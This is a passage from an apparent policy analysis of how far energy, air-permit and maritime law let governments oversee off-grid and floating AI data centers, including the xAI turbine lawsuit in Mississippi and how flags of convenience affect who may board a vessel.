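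Cotton's bill would exempt these suppliers from the Federal Power Act, including its rules on prices, reliability, connections and mergers. A broader clause would exempt them from any federal requirement on matters under the jurisdiction of FERC or the Secretary of Energy. As in New Hampshire, the exemption would end as soon as the supplier connected to the grid. Unlike in New Hampshire, suppliers could build along public roads, and reviews of their plans could cover only how they would restore the road and prepare for storms. Utility Dive notes that environmental, zoning and permitting rules would still apply.

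The bill might change less than it appears to for a plant that serves one site in one state. FERC regulates wholesale sales and interstate transmission, and an isolated plant that sells directly to the data center next door is involved in neither. State utility laws are the bigger obstacle to such a sale. Mike Jacobs of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a US advocacy group, expects utilities to oppose the bill and thinks any deal between utilities and off-grid suppliers would need approval state by state.

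The broader clause could matter more for AI. If Congress later directed the Department of Energy to oversee large computing sites through their power supply, an off-grid supplier could argue that it is exempt, unless the new law ruled that out. The data center would have a weaker argument because the bill has no comparable exemption for suppliers' customers.

The bill has not become law. It went to the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources on the day Cotton introduced it, and PolicyRisk, a website that tracks legislation, lists no cosponsors or votes. A companion version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *DATA Act of 2026* (2026), went to the Committee on Energy and Commerce. Both will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, unless it passes them first.

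### When an off-grid site connects later

The grid's rules will apply to off-grid developers who connect later, as Vantage plans to do in Virginia. In Texas, an off-grid site that later wants more than 75 MW from the grid would have to make the same disclosures and join the same queue as a new project. In the territories of FERC's six grid operators, a site that connects later might have to pay for services that keep the grid stable, even in hours when it draws no power. FERC reasons that a data center with its own power plant still benefits from the grid it is connected to.

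Regulators would have less power over a data center that requests a grid connection after running off-grid for years than over a new one. If the utility refuses the connection, the developer of a new data center may have to abandon it, but one that has run on its own turbines for five years would keep operating. The request would put the site's size, location and backup generators on file, but only years after the first training run.

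## Which permits still bind a land campus that makes its own power?

The exemptions from utility law in New Hampshire and three other states leave pollution, land and water law in place. For a campus that burns gas, the most important of these laws is usually the Clean Air Act, the main US statute on air pollution. It applies to a turbine because of its emissions, whether or not the turbine is connected to the grid.

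### From application to operating permit

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets national limits on pollutants in outdoor air, and each state writes a plan for meeting them. Once the EPA approves a plan, federal courts can enforce it. Lawyers suing xAI over its turbines in Mississippi describe that state's plan in the NAACP's *Complaint* (2026), which they filed for the NAACP, a US civil rights organization. A developer there goes through five steps:

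1. *Application.* Before building, the developer applies for a construction permit and states how much pollution it expects to emit. This applies to small plants too, unless they are on a list of exemptions.
2. *Stricter review.* A plant that could emit 250 tons or more of a regulated pollutant in a year is a "major" source. Its developer must show by computer modeling that the local air will stay within the national limits. It must also use the best available control technology, meaning the greatest reduction that officials consider achievable after weighing the costs.
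3. *Public comment.* The state makes information about a major plant's application public and takes comments.
4. *Construction permit.* The state's permit board either accepts the developer's emission rate or sets a stricter one, which becomes a legal limit.
5. *Operation.* The developer certifies that it has built what the permit describes, starts up, and applies for an operating permit.

If the authorities do not act, citizens can sue. A court can then order the plant to stop and impose a penalty of up to $124,426 a day for each violation.

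### Why the number of turbines matters

The 250-ton threshold depends on what a plant could emit with every turbine running all year. For gas turbines, the pollutant to watch is nitrogen oxides (NOx), a main cause of smog:

tons per year = MW × 8,760 hours × 9.75 × 0.00368 × ppm ÷ 2,000

A turbine that turns 35 percent of its fuel into electricity burns about 9.75 million British thermal units (Btu) of gas per megawatt-hour. Each part per million (ppm) of NOx in the exhaust, measured at the standard 15 percent oxygen, equals 0.00368 pounds of NOx per million Btu of gas burned. A US short ton is 2,000 pounds.

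Simple-cycle turbines release their exhaust heat instead of using it to make steam. A 300 MW plant using them would emit about 700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year at 15 ppm, nearly three times the threshold for the stricter review. Selective catalytic reduction, which adds ammonia to the exhaust and passes it over a catalyst, can cut the concentration to 2 ppm and the total to about 94 tons. The plant would then avoid that review, provided its permit requires the catalyst.

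By this formula, a plant emits 250 tons at about 106 MW without catalysts and at about 800 MW with them. Spare turbines count toward the total unless the permit limits their hours. A 38 MW plant, enough for some frontier training runs, would emit about 90 tons even without catalysts. In Mississippi, it would need an ordinary construction permit but would not have to do the modeling or install the best available controls.

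xAI's plants in Southaven, Mississippi, show how much the controls matter. The NAACP estimates that the first 27 turbines there, with 495 MW between them, could emit about 1,700 tons of NOx a year. The state later gave xAI a permit for 41 different turbines with 1,200 MW and a limit of 423 tons. That is more than twice the power for a quarter of the pollution, and it works out at slightly over 2 ppm.

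### xAI in Memphis

xAI built first and got its permits later. According to the NAACP, it had 16 turbines with about 105 MW at Colossus 1 in Memphis by August 2024, and 35 turbines with 421 MW by the end of March 2025. None had an air permit when it started. An xAI subsidiary eventually obtained one for a different set of turbines, with a limit of 87 tons of NOx a year. In December 2025, the county's air pollution board voted 6–1 to dismiss an appeal by the NAACP and a community group as moot, meaning that nothing was left to decide.

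The legal argument for running turbines this way depends on the turbines being portable. Federal rules treat some portable engines as "nonroad" engines, regulated like those in construction machinery, if they stay in one place for less than a year. These engines don't need power plant permits. At a public meeting about Colossus 1, Brent Mayo, an xAI vice president, said the company would be "copying and pasting" what it had done there.

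### xAI in Southaven

The turbines in Southaven, just across the state line from Memphis, power Colossus 2. In July 2025, Mayo wrote to Mississippi's environmental regulator that xAI believed it could install turbines without permits. The regulator agreed four days later because it considered the turbines mobile, since each would stay on a flatbed trailer, and temporary, since each would leave within 12 months. The first three arrived on August 1, and there were 27 by late December.

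The NAACP responds that federal emission standards cover any turbine that does not propel itself while working, even one on a vehicle, and that the Clean Air Act treats every machine under those standards as a stationary source. It also argues that Mississippi's list of exemptions includes mobile sources but not temporary ones. The physical evidence also favors the NAACP. Each turbine weighs more than 200,000 pounds and is about 100 feet long, according to Greenberg Traurig's *DOJ Motion Raises Questions About Clean Air Act Citizen Suits*, a law firm's account of the case. xAI laid concrete pads under the turbines and installed transformers and gas lines. xAI's strongest defense is that it asked the regulator first and received a written answer.

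In January 2026, the EPA issued new emission standards for turbines and rejected the nonroad argument. Such standards set a national minimum for a type of machine, and a permit can be stricter. *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*, by Earthjustice, one of the NAACP's two legal teams, cites thermal drone footage of unpermitted turbines running at Southaven nearly two weeks after the EPA acted. By mid-May, the number of unpermitted turbines had grown to 57 and xAI planned two more, according to an NAACP filing quoted in *Trump admin tries to block Clean Air Act lawsuit*.

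Meanwhile, the state's permit board unanimously approved xAI's application for the permanent plant on March 10, 2026, three weeks after a public hearing at which nobody spoke in favor. The first trailers had arrived little more than seven months before the approval, and xAI applied only after they came. Emails between state and federal officials, quoted by the NAACP, include the phrase "rush to get this permit finalized". The permit does not cover the mobile turbines. xAI is using those until it finishes the permanent plant, which it expects to do in early 2027, according to Our Tupelo's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit*.

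### The lawsuit

The NAACP sued over the turbines, which had no permits, in April 2026, and in May it asked the court to stop them while the case continued. On June 15, the Justice Department asked to join the case on xAI's side and end it, citing national security and arguing that enforcement of the law belongs to the executive branch. The Pentagon called the data center critical and revealed that the military had used xAI's model Grok to fire thousands of missiles in the Iran war, according to *DOJ intervenes on behalf of xAI in data center gas turbine lawsuit* (DiGangi, 2026). The EPA had rejected the nonroad argument in January. In July, however, its administrator, Lee Zeldin, backed the Justice Department's request, according to *EPA joins DOJ’s legal defense of Musk’s xAI* (Kanu and Wittenberg, 2026).

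On October 19, Judge Debra Brown let the government join the case but ruled that the Clean Air Act gives it no power to end a citizen's suit on its own (The Dispute Index, *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit*, 2026). On October 30, she also refused xAI's request to dismiss the case, holding that the turbines are not mobile sources under Mississippi's plan and that citizen suits are constitutional. The state regulator had told xAI that it needed no permit, but that view did not bind the court (Stan, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*, 2026).

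Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026) notes that the October 30 decision did not settle whether xAI violated the law. Neither October ruling ordered the turbines to stop. By then, the turbines had powered Colossus 2 for about a year, long enough for several training runs.

A fine alone would hardly deter a company in xAI's position. By Thomas's revenue figures, 495 MW of AI computing could earn at least $13 million a day, so the maximum penalty for one violation is less than 1 percent of a day's revenue. An order to stop would cost far more. Tech Policy Press' *Environmental Lawsuits Present Roadblock for the AI Data Center Boom* notes that the order the NAACP requested in May could force the Colossus data centers to pause operations. The threat is weaker at Colossus 1, which now has a grid connection.

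### Elsewhere, permits have caused longer delays

xAI's experience is not typical, because it had a regulator willing to exempt its turbines. In New Jersey, the cloud company Nebius has struggled to get an air permit for a 400 MW gas plant. It has a $17.4 billion contract to supply computing to Microsoft from the site, in nine installments, and Cleanview reports that seven of them depend on the plant starting in 2026. An air permit can therefore hold up a very large project when officials do not waive it.

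Some states have made other reviews easier to pass or avoid. In 2025, Ohio created a 45-day approval process for power plants behind the meter, with no public notice or hearing and no duty to consult local officials. In Wyoming, developers have avoided an 18-month siting review by building in existing industrial parks, according to Thomas. These shortcuts do not replace the federal air permit, which becomes one of the few ways the public learns about a plant before construction. A July 2025 executive order also made faster permitting of data centers a federal priority.

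### The pipeline, the land and the water

The state's rejection of the pipeline left Project Jupiter, the Stargate campus in New Mexico, without gas for its planned fuel cells, even though the campus had strong local government support. Doña Ana County approved $165 billion in industrial revenue bonds for it, more than the state's annual economic output, and a 30-year property tax abatement. Thomas's satellite analysis suggests the campus will probably miss its 2027 opening date.

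A pipeline is easier to block than a power plant because it has to cross other people's land. The county could approve everything within the campus, but it could not grant the developers a route across state-controlled land. Large sites have no good substitute for a pipeline. A gigawatt plant burns at least 1.3 million tonnes of liquefied gas a year, and a road tanker holds about 20 tonnes, so the plant would need around 180 deliveries a day. A 20 MW plant would need only about four. Refusing a pipeline can therefore stop a giant campus, but not a site just large enough for a single frontier training run.

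Zoning, the local rules on how owners may use land, gives officials broader grounds for refusal than an air permit, which covers emissions. A council that has to rezone farmland for a data center can usually consider noise, traffic and the character of the area. Local opposition had delayed $64 billion of US data center projects by March 2025, according to research cited in Troutman Pepper Locke's *Off-Grid Data Centers*. Residents worried about water, property values, energy bills and tax breaks. Zoning powers vary by place, however, and counties in Texas, the state with the most planned on-site capacity, generally have none.

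Water can also limit where a developer builds. At the rate for conventional cooling towers, a 300 MW site would use about 7.5 billion liters a year, and the developer needs either a supplier or the right to pump that much. Some turbines also use water, such as xAI's larger mobile units, which inject it to reduce NOx. A closed system that rejects heat to the air avoids most of the water needed for cooling but uses more electricity, so a developer who is refused water is more likely to change the design than to abandon the project.

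### A campus with no smokestack

A campus that runs entirely on solar panels and batteries does not need an air permit for its power supply. It also needs no gas pipeline, so it avoids the two controls that have delayed Nebius and Project Jupiter. But it needs far more land than a gas-powered campus. Peter Perri, an investor quoted by Troutman Pepper Locke, says a gigawatt of gas power takes about 40 acres and a gigawatt of solar takes about 5,000. The solar figure is about right for a plant that reaches a gigawatt at noon. Supplying a constant gigawatt would take roughly four times as much land, or 31 square miles, if the panels average a quarter of their maximum output.

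A 20 MW training site would need around 400 acres of solar panels, plus batteries. Using that much land gives landowners and any zoning officials more chances to refuse. But a project on a remote ranch with a willing owner and no zoning may need very few permits.

Most solar proposals include gas generators as backup, so the Clean Air Act still applies, though less strictly. If a permit limited the 300 MW plant in the earlier example to running a tenth of the year, the plant could emit about 70 tons of NOx without a catalyst. The state would still have an application on file listing the generators and their capacity.

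### Can a permit office ask what the computers are for?

Air permits are most useful to AI oversight as a source of information, because developers usually have to apply for them before construction. Even xAI's exempt turbines left a record, because the company's consultants kept emailing the state regulator about them. The NAACP used those emails to list the turbines by model and date of arrival. A reader could use the file to estimate how many chips the site can power, although the forms do not cover chips or training runs.

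Officials can also refuse a permit. The broadest wording they could cite in the Clean Air Act is in the aims of the stricter review, under which a state should allow more pollution only after "careful evaluation of all the consequences of such a decision". An official might try to count the risks of an AI model among those consequences, but that would be a bold reading of a law about air quality, and a developer would surely challenge it. The question would not arise for a plant small enough to avoid the stricter review.

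A court can interrupt a plant that is running, but the developer can end the interruption by complying. The NAACP wants xAI to stop the mobile turbines until it has permits and proper controls for them. xAI already has a permit for the permanent plant, so it might lose only months of power even if the NAACP wins everything it asks for. The federal government is so far the only official body to raise the data center's AI work in the case, and it did so to keep the turbines running.

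## Which state has authority over a data center at sea?

A gas-powered data center on a barge at an American quay needs much the same permits as one on land. If tugs take it out to sea, the nearest country's authority over it decreases in stages, and some of that authority extends to 200 nautical miles. The 1982 *United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea*, available online from InforMEA, defines these stages. The United States has never ratified the Convention but accepts most of its rules on sea zones as customary law.

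### From the quay to the high seas

A coastal state has the same sovereignty in its ports as on land, and a ship's foreign flag does little to limit it. The state can set conditions for entry, and under Article 25 it may stop an incoming ship that breaks them.

Under Article 2, the state is also sovereign over its territorial sea, which extends out to 12 nautical miles, and over the seabed below and the air above. Foreign ships have a right of "innocent passage" there, but Article 18 requires passage to be continuous and expeditious, so a barge that anchors to run its servers doesn't qualify. A ship that trained a model while sailing along the coast would be a harder case. The state could plausibly argue that its passage wasn't innocent, because Article 19 counts "any other activity not having a direct bearing on passage" as non-innocent. The state would have a weaker case against a ship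 whose chips were switched off, because Article 21 mostly stops it from regulating the equipment of passing ships.

Between 12 and 200 nautical miles, the barge is in the EEZ, where the coastal state has only specific powers. Article 56 gives it sovereign rights over natural resources and "the production of energy from the water, currents and winds", as well as jurisdiction over installations and protection of the marine environment. That protection can cover heat as well as fuel spills, because Article 1 defines pollution to include energy that is likely to harm marine life. The nuclear barge that ABS designed would release almost 200 MW of heat into the sea. Article 60 adds an exclusive right to authorize and regulate artificial islands, and installations with an economic purpose. Other states keep their freedom to sail through the zone and lay cables in it.

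Article 89 bars every state from claiming sovereignty over the high seas. Article 87 opens these waters to all states and expressly gives them the freedom to build artificial islands and other installations. A company can use that freedom only through a state. A ship is tied to a state by its flag. Article 92 requires it to sail under one flag only and, with few exceptions, puts it under the flag state's exclusive jurisdiction.

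The Convention has no equally clear rule for an installation on the high seas. McDonough Monroy, a researcher at Ghent University's Maritime Institute, infers from Articles 208 and 214 that a state keeps jurisdiction over an installation it deploys. This is sensible, but the articles concern pollution from seabed activities, and a floating data center may never touch the seabed.

| Location of the barge | If it is a ship | If it is an installation |
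|---|---|---|
| Port | Coastal state, alongside the flag state | Coastal state |
| Territorial sea, to 12 nautical miles | Coastal state, with limits if the ship is only passing | Coastal state |
| EEZ, to 200 nautical miles | Flag state, except for matters such as pollution and energy from water or wind | Coastal state |
| High seas | Flag state | Probably the state that deployed it |

A platform that stands on the seabed can stay under the coastal state's authority even beyond 200 nautical miles. Article 80 extends the rules on installations to the continental shelf, which in some places reaches farther than the EEZ.

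### Ship or installation?

The difference matters most in the EEZ. Under Article 60, the coastal state may "authorize and regulate the construction, operation and use" of an installation. This power is broader than any that American air regulators or grid operators have, because the article does not limit the grounds for refusal to pollution or reliability. A coastal state could, for instance, require the owner to report large training runs, or forbid them, but it would first have to pass a law to do so.

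If the barge is a ship, the coastal state has a much weaker claim to authority over it. Suppose it anchors 50 miles out, burns its own gas and sells computing by satellite. The coastal state could argue that this has nothing to do with navigation, the freedom that Article 58 protects. The flag state could reply that it, not the coastal state, governs what a ship's computers do on board. Where the Convention gives a right to neither side, Article 59 provides only that they should settle the conflict "on the basis of equity". No court is known to have ruled on a data center in this position, and the Convention does not define "ship" or "installation".

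The case for treating a barge as an installation is stronger if it stays moored in one place for years. According to *Floating Nuclear Power Plants, Nonproliferation Norms, and the Law of the Sea* (2026), a chapter in a book edited by James Kraska and Khanssa Lagdami, a floating plant fixed in the exclusive economic zone is an installation and the coastal state's responsibility, whatever flag it flies, while the flag state is responsible for an unfixed plant if it counts as a ship. The chapter's argument follows earlier research on oil rigs. A group of experts on nuclear liability took a similar view of who is responsible for accidents at a floating reactor.

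The barge's owner could reasonably argue that it is a ship. Russia registers its floating nuclear plants as ships. Deepwater oil rigs also fly flags, and according to research cited in the same chapter, the flag state has exclusive jurisdiction over them even in the EEZ. The owner could also point out that tugs might tow the barge away next week. No article sets a minimum stay, so a barge that moved a few miles every few months might keep its status as a ship, much as xAI kept its turbines in Mississippi on trailers.

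Panthalassa's drifting wave nodes look more like ships. Energy Digital's *Panthalassa* reports that each node is towed out to sea lying flat, then flips upright and steers by the shape of its hull. It never attaches to anything, so it would not count as an installation if the test is whether a plant is fixed in place. The company is also working with classification societies, including Lloyd's Register, according to Construction Digital's *US Start-up Raises US$140m for Wave-Powered Data Centres*.

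A node has no crew, but Article 94 requires the flag state to ensure that every ship is in the charge of a qualified master and officers. If they work from an office on shore, the flag state has to control that office too, which it may struggle to do, according to *Exercising Flag State Jurisdiction over Land-Based Remote Operation Centres*. Bouyayachen (2026), in *Is the Captain a Code?*, asks whether flag states still have effective control when algorithms make navigation decisions.

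Whether a wave node counts as a ship may not matter much inside the EEZ. The coastal state's rights over energy from the water apply to the activity, so the owner would need its consent even if the node is a ship. A barge that runs on gas or a reactor takes no energy from the sea, so this rule doesn't apply to it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Compute on the High Seas* (2026) places the nodes hundreds of miles from any coast, which could be inside or outside the EEZ, since its outer limit is about 230 land miles from shore.

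A towed platform's legal status may change during its voyage. Samsung's Texas units would cross from Korea, and Seatrium's hull has no propulsion. On the way, the owner would want the platform to count as a ship so that it has the right to pass through other countries' waters. McDonough Monroy thinks a barge might qualify even if it needs other vessels to move it. But SOLAS, the main treaty on ship safety, applies to ships with mechanical propulsion. At a 2023 symposium, an official of the International Maritime Organization asked whether it covers a nuclear plant under tow. A platform carried on another ship's deck could instead count as cargo. Once the platform is moored at its destination, the arguments about its status are the same as for any other moored barge.

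### American permits offshore

In the United States, state waters generally extend about 3 nautical miles from shore, and both state and federal law apply there. Beyond that line, federal agencies have authority. The floating reactors that Offshore Power Systems planned for New Jersey in the 1970s would have been inside the line, so they would have needed both state and federal approval.

Several federal permits could apply to a data center offshore:

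- The Army Corps of Engineers has to approve structures in navigable waters and installations fixed to the outer continental shelf.
- The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission licenses wave and tidal power plants.
- The Clean Water Act requires a permit for discharges, and the law counts heat as a pollutant.

Beyond 3 nautical miles, the Clean Water Act's permit rule exempts vessels and other floating craft, but the Environmental Protection Agency's regulations limit the exemption to craft in use as transportation. The owner of a moored data center would therefore still need a permit to discharge warm water, even if they called it a ship.

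A project that needs a federal permit usually also goes through an environmental review. Chin and colleagues write that most maritime jurisdictions require an environmental impact assessment and enforceable monitoring during operation. These reviews would give officials the site's location, its cooling design and probably the size of its power plant. But a foreign-flagged node on the high seas would not need most of these permits.

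### What follows the operator

States can also regulate their own citizens and companies abroad, under what lawyers call the nationality principle. The United States can therefore regulate an American company that runs a data center in the middle of the Pacific. Such a company has bank accounts, offices and staff on land, so a court can enforce orders against it without sending anyone to sea. Panthalassa, for example, has its headquarters in Oregon and its factory in Washington State.

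*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) estimates how far this principle might extend American authority over data centers abroad. The researchers searched for projects in 193 countries with Perplexity, an AI search tool, and checked the results by hand. They found 775 existing or planned projects, worth $360 billion in total, in 123 countries. Few owners publish the number of chips at a site, so the researchers used investment as a stand-in for computing capacity.

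| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| US company | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese company | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Local company | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign company | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

American companies run fewer than a fifth of the projects but almost half by value, because they run the big ones. The researchers then added the data centers inside the United States, which hold 54 percent of world capacity by one industry estimate:

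0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) ≈ 0.76

By this rough estimate, the US government could claim some jurisdiction over about 76 percent of the world's computing capacity. The 54 percent comes from a count of hyperscale (very large) data centers. Richardson and colleagues warn that Chinese projects are probably underreported, but more than a third of the foreign investment has no known operator, and some of those operators may be American. The search ended in the third quarter of 2024, before much of the current building boom.

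A state can claim jurisdiction over a data center without being able to control it. On land, the host country has its own claim, and Richardson and colleagues expect the United States to have to negotiate with it. The high seas have no host country, so the operator's home state has to deal only with the flag state. But the home state still needs a law to enforce. American courts presume that a statute applies only inside the country unless Congress clearly provides otherwise, so an AI law with no provision for data centers at sea might not cover them. A company can also move its headquarters to another country, although moving its engineers and investors is harder.

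The US government can require an export license for the first sale of American-designed chips and for later transfers between foreign countries. In the 775-center study, every AI project with published details of its GPUs used American designs. The export rules classify destinations largely by country, so they are hard to apply to a vessel on the high seas. A seller would presumably have to consider the vessel's flag and its owner's nationality.

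Governments can also regulate a data center at sea through its data link. Under Article 79, a coastal state can set conditions for cables that enter its territory or territorial sea. It generally may not block cables on its continental shelf, and every state is free to lay them across the high seas. In the United States, a cable landing needs a license from the Federal Communications Commission, which also licenses satellite operators. Panthalassa's nodes connect to shore only through SpaceX's Starlink, according to Energy Digital. A US order to SpaceX could therefore cut off all of the nodes at once.

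Cutting the data link would end a business that sells a model's responses to users. It would do less to stop a training run on a single barge, because the operator can load the data in port and the chips can work without an outside connection. The finished model might take up a couple of terabytes, which a crew member could carry ashore on a pocket-sized drive.

### The barge that declared independence

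On October 31, 2023, the day after the US president signed an executive order on AI, Del Complex announced a plan to escape such rules. Each "BlueSea Frontier Compute Cluster" would be a barge in international waters that carried 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips and operated as a sovereign state. TechRadar's *The first AI nation?* valued the chips at $500 million. The barge would have a permanent population and a private security force to deal with "kinetic threats", according to Tom's Hardware's *Del Complex Proposes Floating AI Data Centers in the Ocean*.

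There was no barge, and Vice reported that Del Complex, which called itself an "alternate reality corporation", was not a real AI company. Its website had AI-generated pictures with garbled text, and it sold clothing and digital collectibles. Vice traced the project to Sterling Crispin, an artist and software developer, and DatacenterDynamics' *Solar-powered AI barges loaded with GPUs proposed to bypass AI regulations* suggested it might be satire. Some readers still took it seriously. John Carmack, a well-known programmer who runs an AI company, asked on Twitter how the batteries would work.

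The legal claim is worth testing because a real barge of that size could do serious training. At the chip speeds assumed earlier, 10,000 H100s would finish a training run of 10^26 operations in roughly four to ten months.

Del Complex relied on the Montevideo Convention of 1933, which requires a state to have a permanent population, a defined territory, a government and the capacity to deal with other states. It offered its workers as the population and the edges of the barge as the territory. Tom's Hardware thought this might meet the requirements on paper, but under Article 60 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, even an artificial island does not have the status of an island or a territorial sea of its own. McDonough Monroy, who took the company at its word, notes that the same convention treats a platform or a ship as under a state's jurisdiction, not as a state.

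General international law governs the creation of states, so the Convention alone does not settle the question. How governments behave matters more, and the precedent is discouraging. In 1967, a British family occupied a wartime sea fort off the English coast, then on the high seas, and declared it the Principality of Sealand. No government has ever recognized it, and in 1987 Britain extended its territorial sea to 12 nautical miles, which put the fort inside British waters.

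Recognition as a state would not have solved Del Complex's practical problems either. It would still need to buy American chips under American export rules, and its American staff would still be American citizens. If the barge flew no flag and no state claimed it, McDonough Monroy expects that any state might be able to enforce its laws on board.

McDonough Monroy suggests that Del Complex would do better to register its barges in a country sympathetic to its aims. A real company could do the same. Article 91 lets each state set its own conditions for registering ships. It requires a "genuine link" between the state and the ship, but the Convention does not define that link.

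## Could a flag of convenience protect a floating data center from seizure?

A flag of convenience is a registration in a country with which the ship's owner has little real connection, a legal and very common practice. *Registration of ships and fraudulent registration matters*, a guide from the UN's shipping agency, the IMO, distinguishes closed registries, which accept only ships whose owners or crews have ties to the country, from open registries, which also accept foreign owners. Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands run the largest open registries. Shipowners choose them for low taxes and the freedom to hire crews from anywhere. An AI company might choose one because a ship on the high seas is normally subject only to its flag state's jurisdiction, and a small country with no AI law and no navy would leave the company largely alone.

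### Why the genuine link is weak

The "genuine link" that Article 91 of the Convention on the Law of the Sea requires between a ship and its flag state does little to prevent this. In a 1999 case about the tanker *Saiga*, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that the link is there to help flag states carry out their duties, and that other countries cannot use it to challenge a registration. A navy that meets a barge with a Californian owner and a Liberian flag therefore has to accept the flag. Under Article 94, a government that thinks the flag state is neglecting its duties can report the facts to it, and the flag state must then investigate.

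Governments have tried to tighten the rules on ship registration. A 1986 UN convention set standards for registries, but to take effect it needs 40 member countries with a quarter of the world's tonnage, and only 15 had joined by March 2020. In June 2026, the IMO published *Guidelines on the registration of ships* (2026), which advise registries to verify who owns a ship, check sanctions lists and demand proof that the previous registry has removed the ship. The guidelines are voluntary. They also rely on the permanent number that most merchant ships keep for life, and they acknowledge that some ships have none because of their size or type. Barges without engines generally fall outside this numbering scheme, so a data center barge could be harder for officials to track through name changes than a tanker.

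The tribunal treats a ship, everything on it and everyone involved in its operation as a single unit linked to the flag state, so a barge's chips would come under the flag state along with the hull. Bouyayachen suggests a stricter reading of existing law, under which a flag state that cannot audit a ship's automated systems has, on the face of it, failed to exercise jurisdiction. By that standard, few small registries could take on a data center. But the proposal concerns navigation software, and a flag state's failure would still not give another country the right to board.

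### How the shadow fleet uses flags

The best evidence of how much a flag protects a vessel comes from the shadow fleet, the tankers with obscure ownership, insurance or registration that carry sanctioned oil. Russia has relied on them since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. France's defense minister says they carry 80 percent of Russia's oil exports, according to EU Insider's *Europe Agrees to Board More Shadow-Fleet Tankers*.

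Estimates of the shadow fleet's size vary with the definition. Ukraine's government had 1,337 ships in its catalog in February 2026, according to the encyclopedia article *Russian shadow fleet*. Britain counts more than 700, according to *EU Sends Warning To Russia As It Boards ‘Shadow Fleet’ Tanker* (Cook, 2026). Fewer are at work at any one time. Figures from the KSE Institute (2026), part of the Kyiv School of Economics, imply that about 340 shadow tankers carried Russian oil in the first quarter of 2026.

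Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine tracks 1100+ tankers in Russia’s shadow fleet* reports that Ukraine, the EU or the United States had sanctioned most of the tankers that Ukrainian intelligence was following in December 2025. The EU has now sanctioned 677 vessels and Britain 655. Sanctions make it harder to insure a ship or find it a port, but do not stop it from sailing.

Owners respond by changing their ships' names and flags and by switching off or falsifying tracking signals. *Russia's Shadow Fleet under Pressure*, from the Polish research institute PISM, found that 61 percent of the sanctioned tankers had changed flag at least twice. In early 2026, 65 percent of shadow tankers flew the flags of Cameroon, Russia or Sierra Leone, according to the KSE Institute's (2026) tracker.

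A flag of convenience comes from a real registry, whereas a ship with a false flag claims a nationality that no country has given it. *IMO Identifies Nearly 600 Ships Flying False Flags as Maritime Fraud Expands* (Schuler, 2026) reports 587 falsely flagged vessels in November 2026, up from 529 in April. Nearly 40 countries have complained that their flags are being misused, including some that run no international registry. If an AI company's floating data center flew a false flag, foreign navies would have a reason to board it that a flag of convenience would not give them.

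### When may officials board a foreign ship?

International law allows it on five main grounds:

| Ground | Where it applies | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Consent of the flag state | Anywhere outside another state's territorial sea | Whatever the flag state agrees to |
| No nationality (Article 110) | High seas and exclusive economic zones | Boarding and a check of the ship's papers |
| Port state control | Ports | Inspection, and detention until the owner fixes any faults |
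| UN Security Council resolution | Wherever the resolution specifies | Whatever the resolution authorizes |
| Coastal state powers | Territorial sea, and for some purposes the exclusive economic zone | Enforcement of the coastal state's own laws, within limits |

Article 110 also covers piracy, the slave trade, unauthorized broadcasting and ships that secretly share the warship's nationality, but not computing. Under Article 92, a ship that sails under two flags and uses whichever suits it counts as having none. If a warship boards on a suspicion that proves unfounded, and the ship did nothing to justify it, the owner is entitled to compensation for any loss. By Thomas's revenue figures, mistakenly stopping a 30 MW data center would cost around $900,000 a day.

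Port inspections are the most routine of these controls. Inspectors can hold a ship over its safety equipment, pollution controls or crew conditions without suspecting a crime. They rely partly on certificates, which owners can forge. European port authorities discussed the problem at their 2026 meeting, according to Maritime Logistics Professional's *Paris MoU Tackles Fraudulent Certificates* (2026). A barge can avoid inspectors by never entering a port, but they can reach it on any day it is moored at a quay.

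Security Council resolutions can override a flag state's refusal. In 2016, for example, the Council authorized inspections on the high seas off Libya to enforce an arms embargo, provided that the inspecting state first made a good-faith effort to get the flag state's consent. Any of the five permanent members could veto a similar resolution on data centers, and the United States, China and Russia would probably worry about setting a precedent for inspecting their own data centers.

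### The *So San* and the Proliferation Security Initiative

The right to board a ship does not always include the right to seize its cargo. The United States and Spain encountered this limit on December 9, 2002, when the Spanish frigate *Navarra* intercepted the freighter *So San* in the Arabian Sea. Ahlström (2005) writes in *The Proliferation Security Initiative* that the boarding party found 15 North Korean ballistic missiles under sacks of cement. The ship was registered in Cambodia, although accounts differ on whether it was flying the Cambodian flag.

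Doubts about the ship's flag could justify boarding it, but they gave no one the right to seize the missiles. Yemen had bought them, and the White House said that no provision of international law prohibited Yemen from accepting them. The ship sailed on with its cargo. *Fighting nuclear proliferation on the high seas*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, describes how this embarrassed the Spanish officials who had ordered their forces to fire at the ship and board it.

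President George W. Bush announced the Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI) in May 2003. Its members promise to intercept shipments of weapons of mass destruction and related goods, share intelligence and strengthen their own laws. It began with 11 countries and had 107 by 2019, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI) At a Glance*. The PSI is not a treaty, has no secretariat and creates no new boarding rights. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Proliferation Security Initiative* describes a "broken tail-light" approach, in which officials look for any lawful reason to stop a suspicious ship, much as police might stop a car.

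The PSI's best-known success was a search in port. In autumn 2003, Germany learned that the *BBC China*, a German-owned ship flying the flag of Antigua and Barbuda, was carrying parts for uranium-enriching centrifuges to Libya. The parts came from the network of A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani scientist who sold nuclear technology. The owner agreed to divert the ship to Italy, where Italian law applied and inspectors could unload the containers more easily than at sea. Libya gave up its weapons programs that December. Officials said the seizure helped persuade it, but some accounts dispute whether the PSI deserves credit for the operation, according to the encyclopedia entry *proliferation security initiative*. The case is also a weak guide to what happens when an owner refuses to cooperate.

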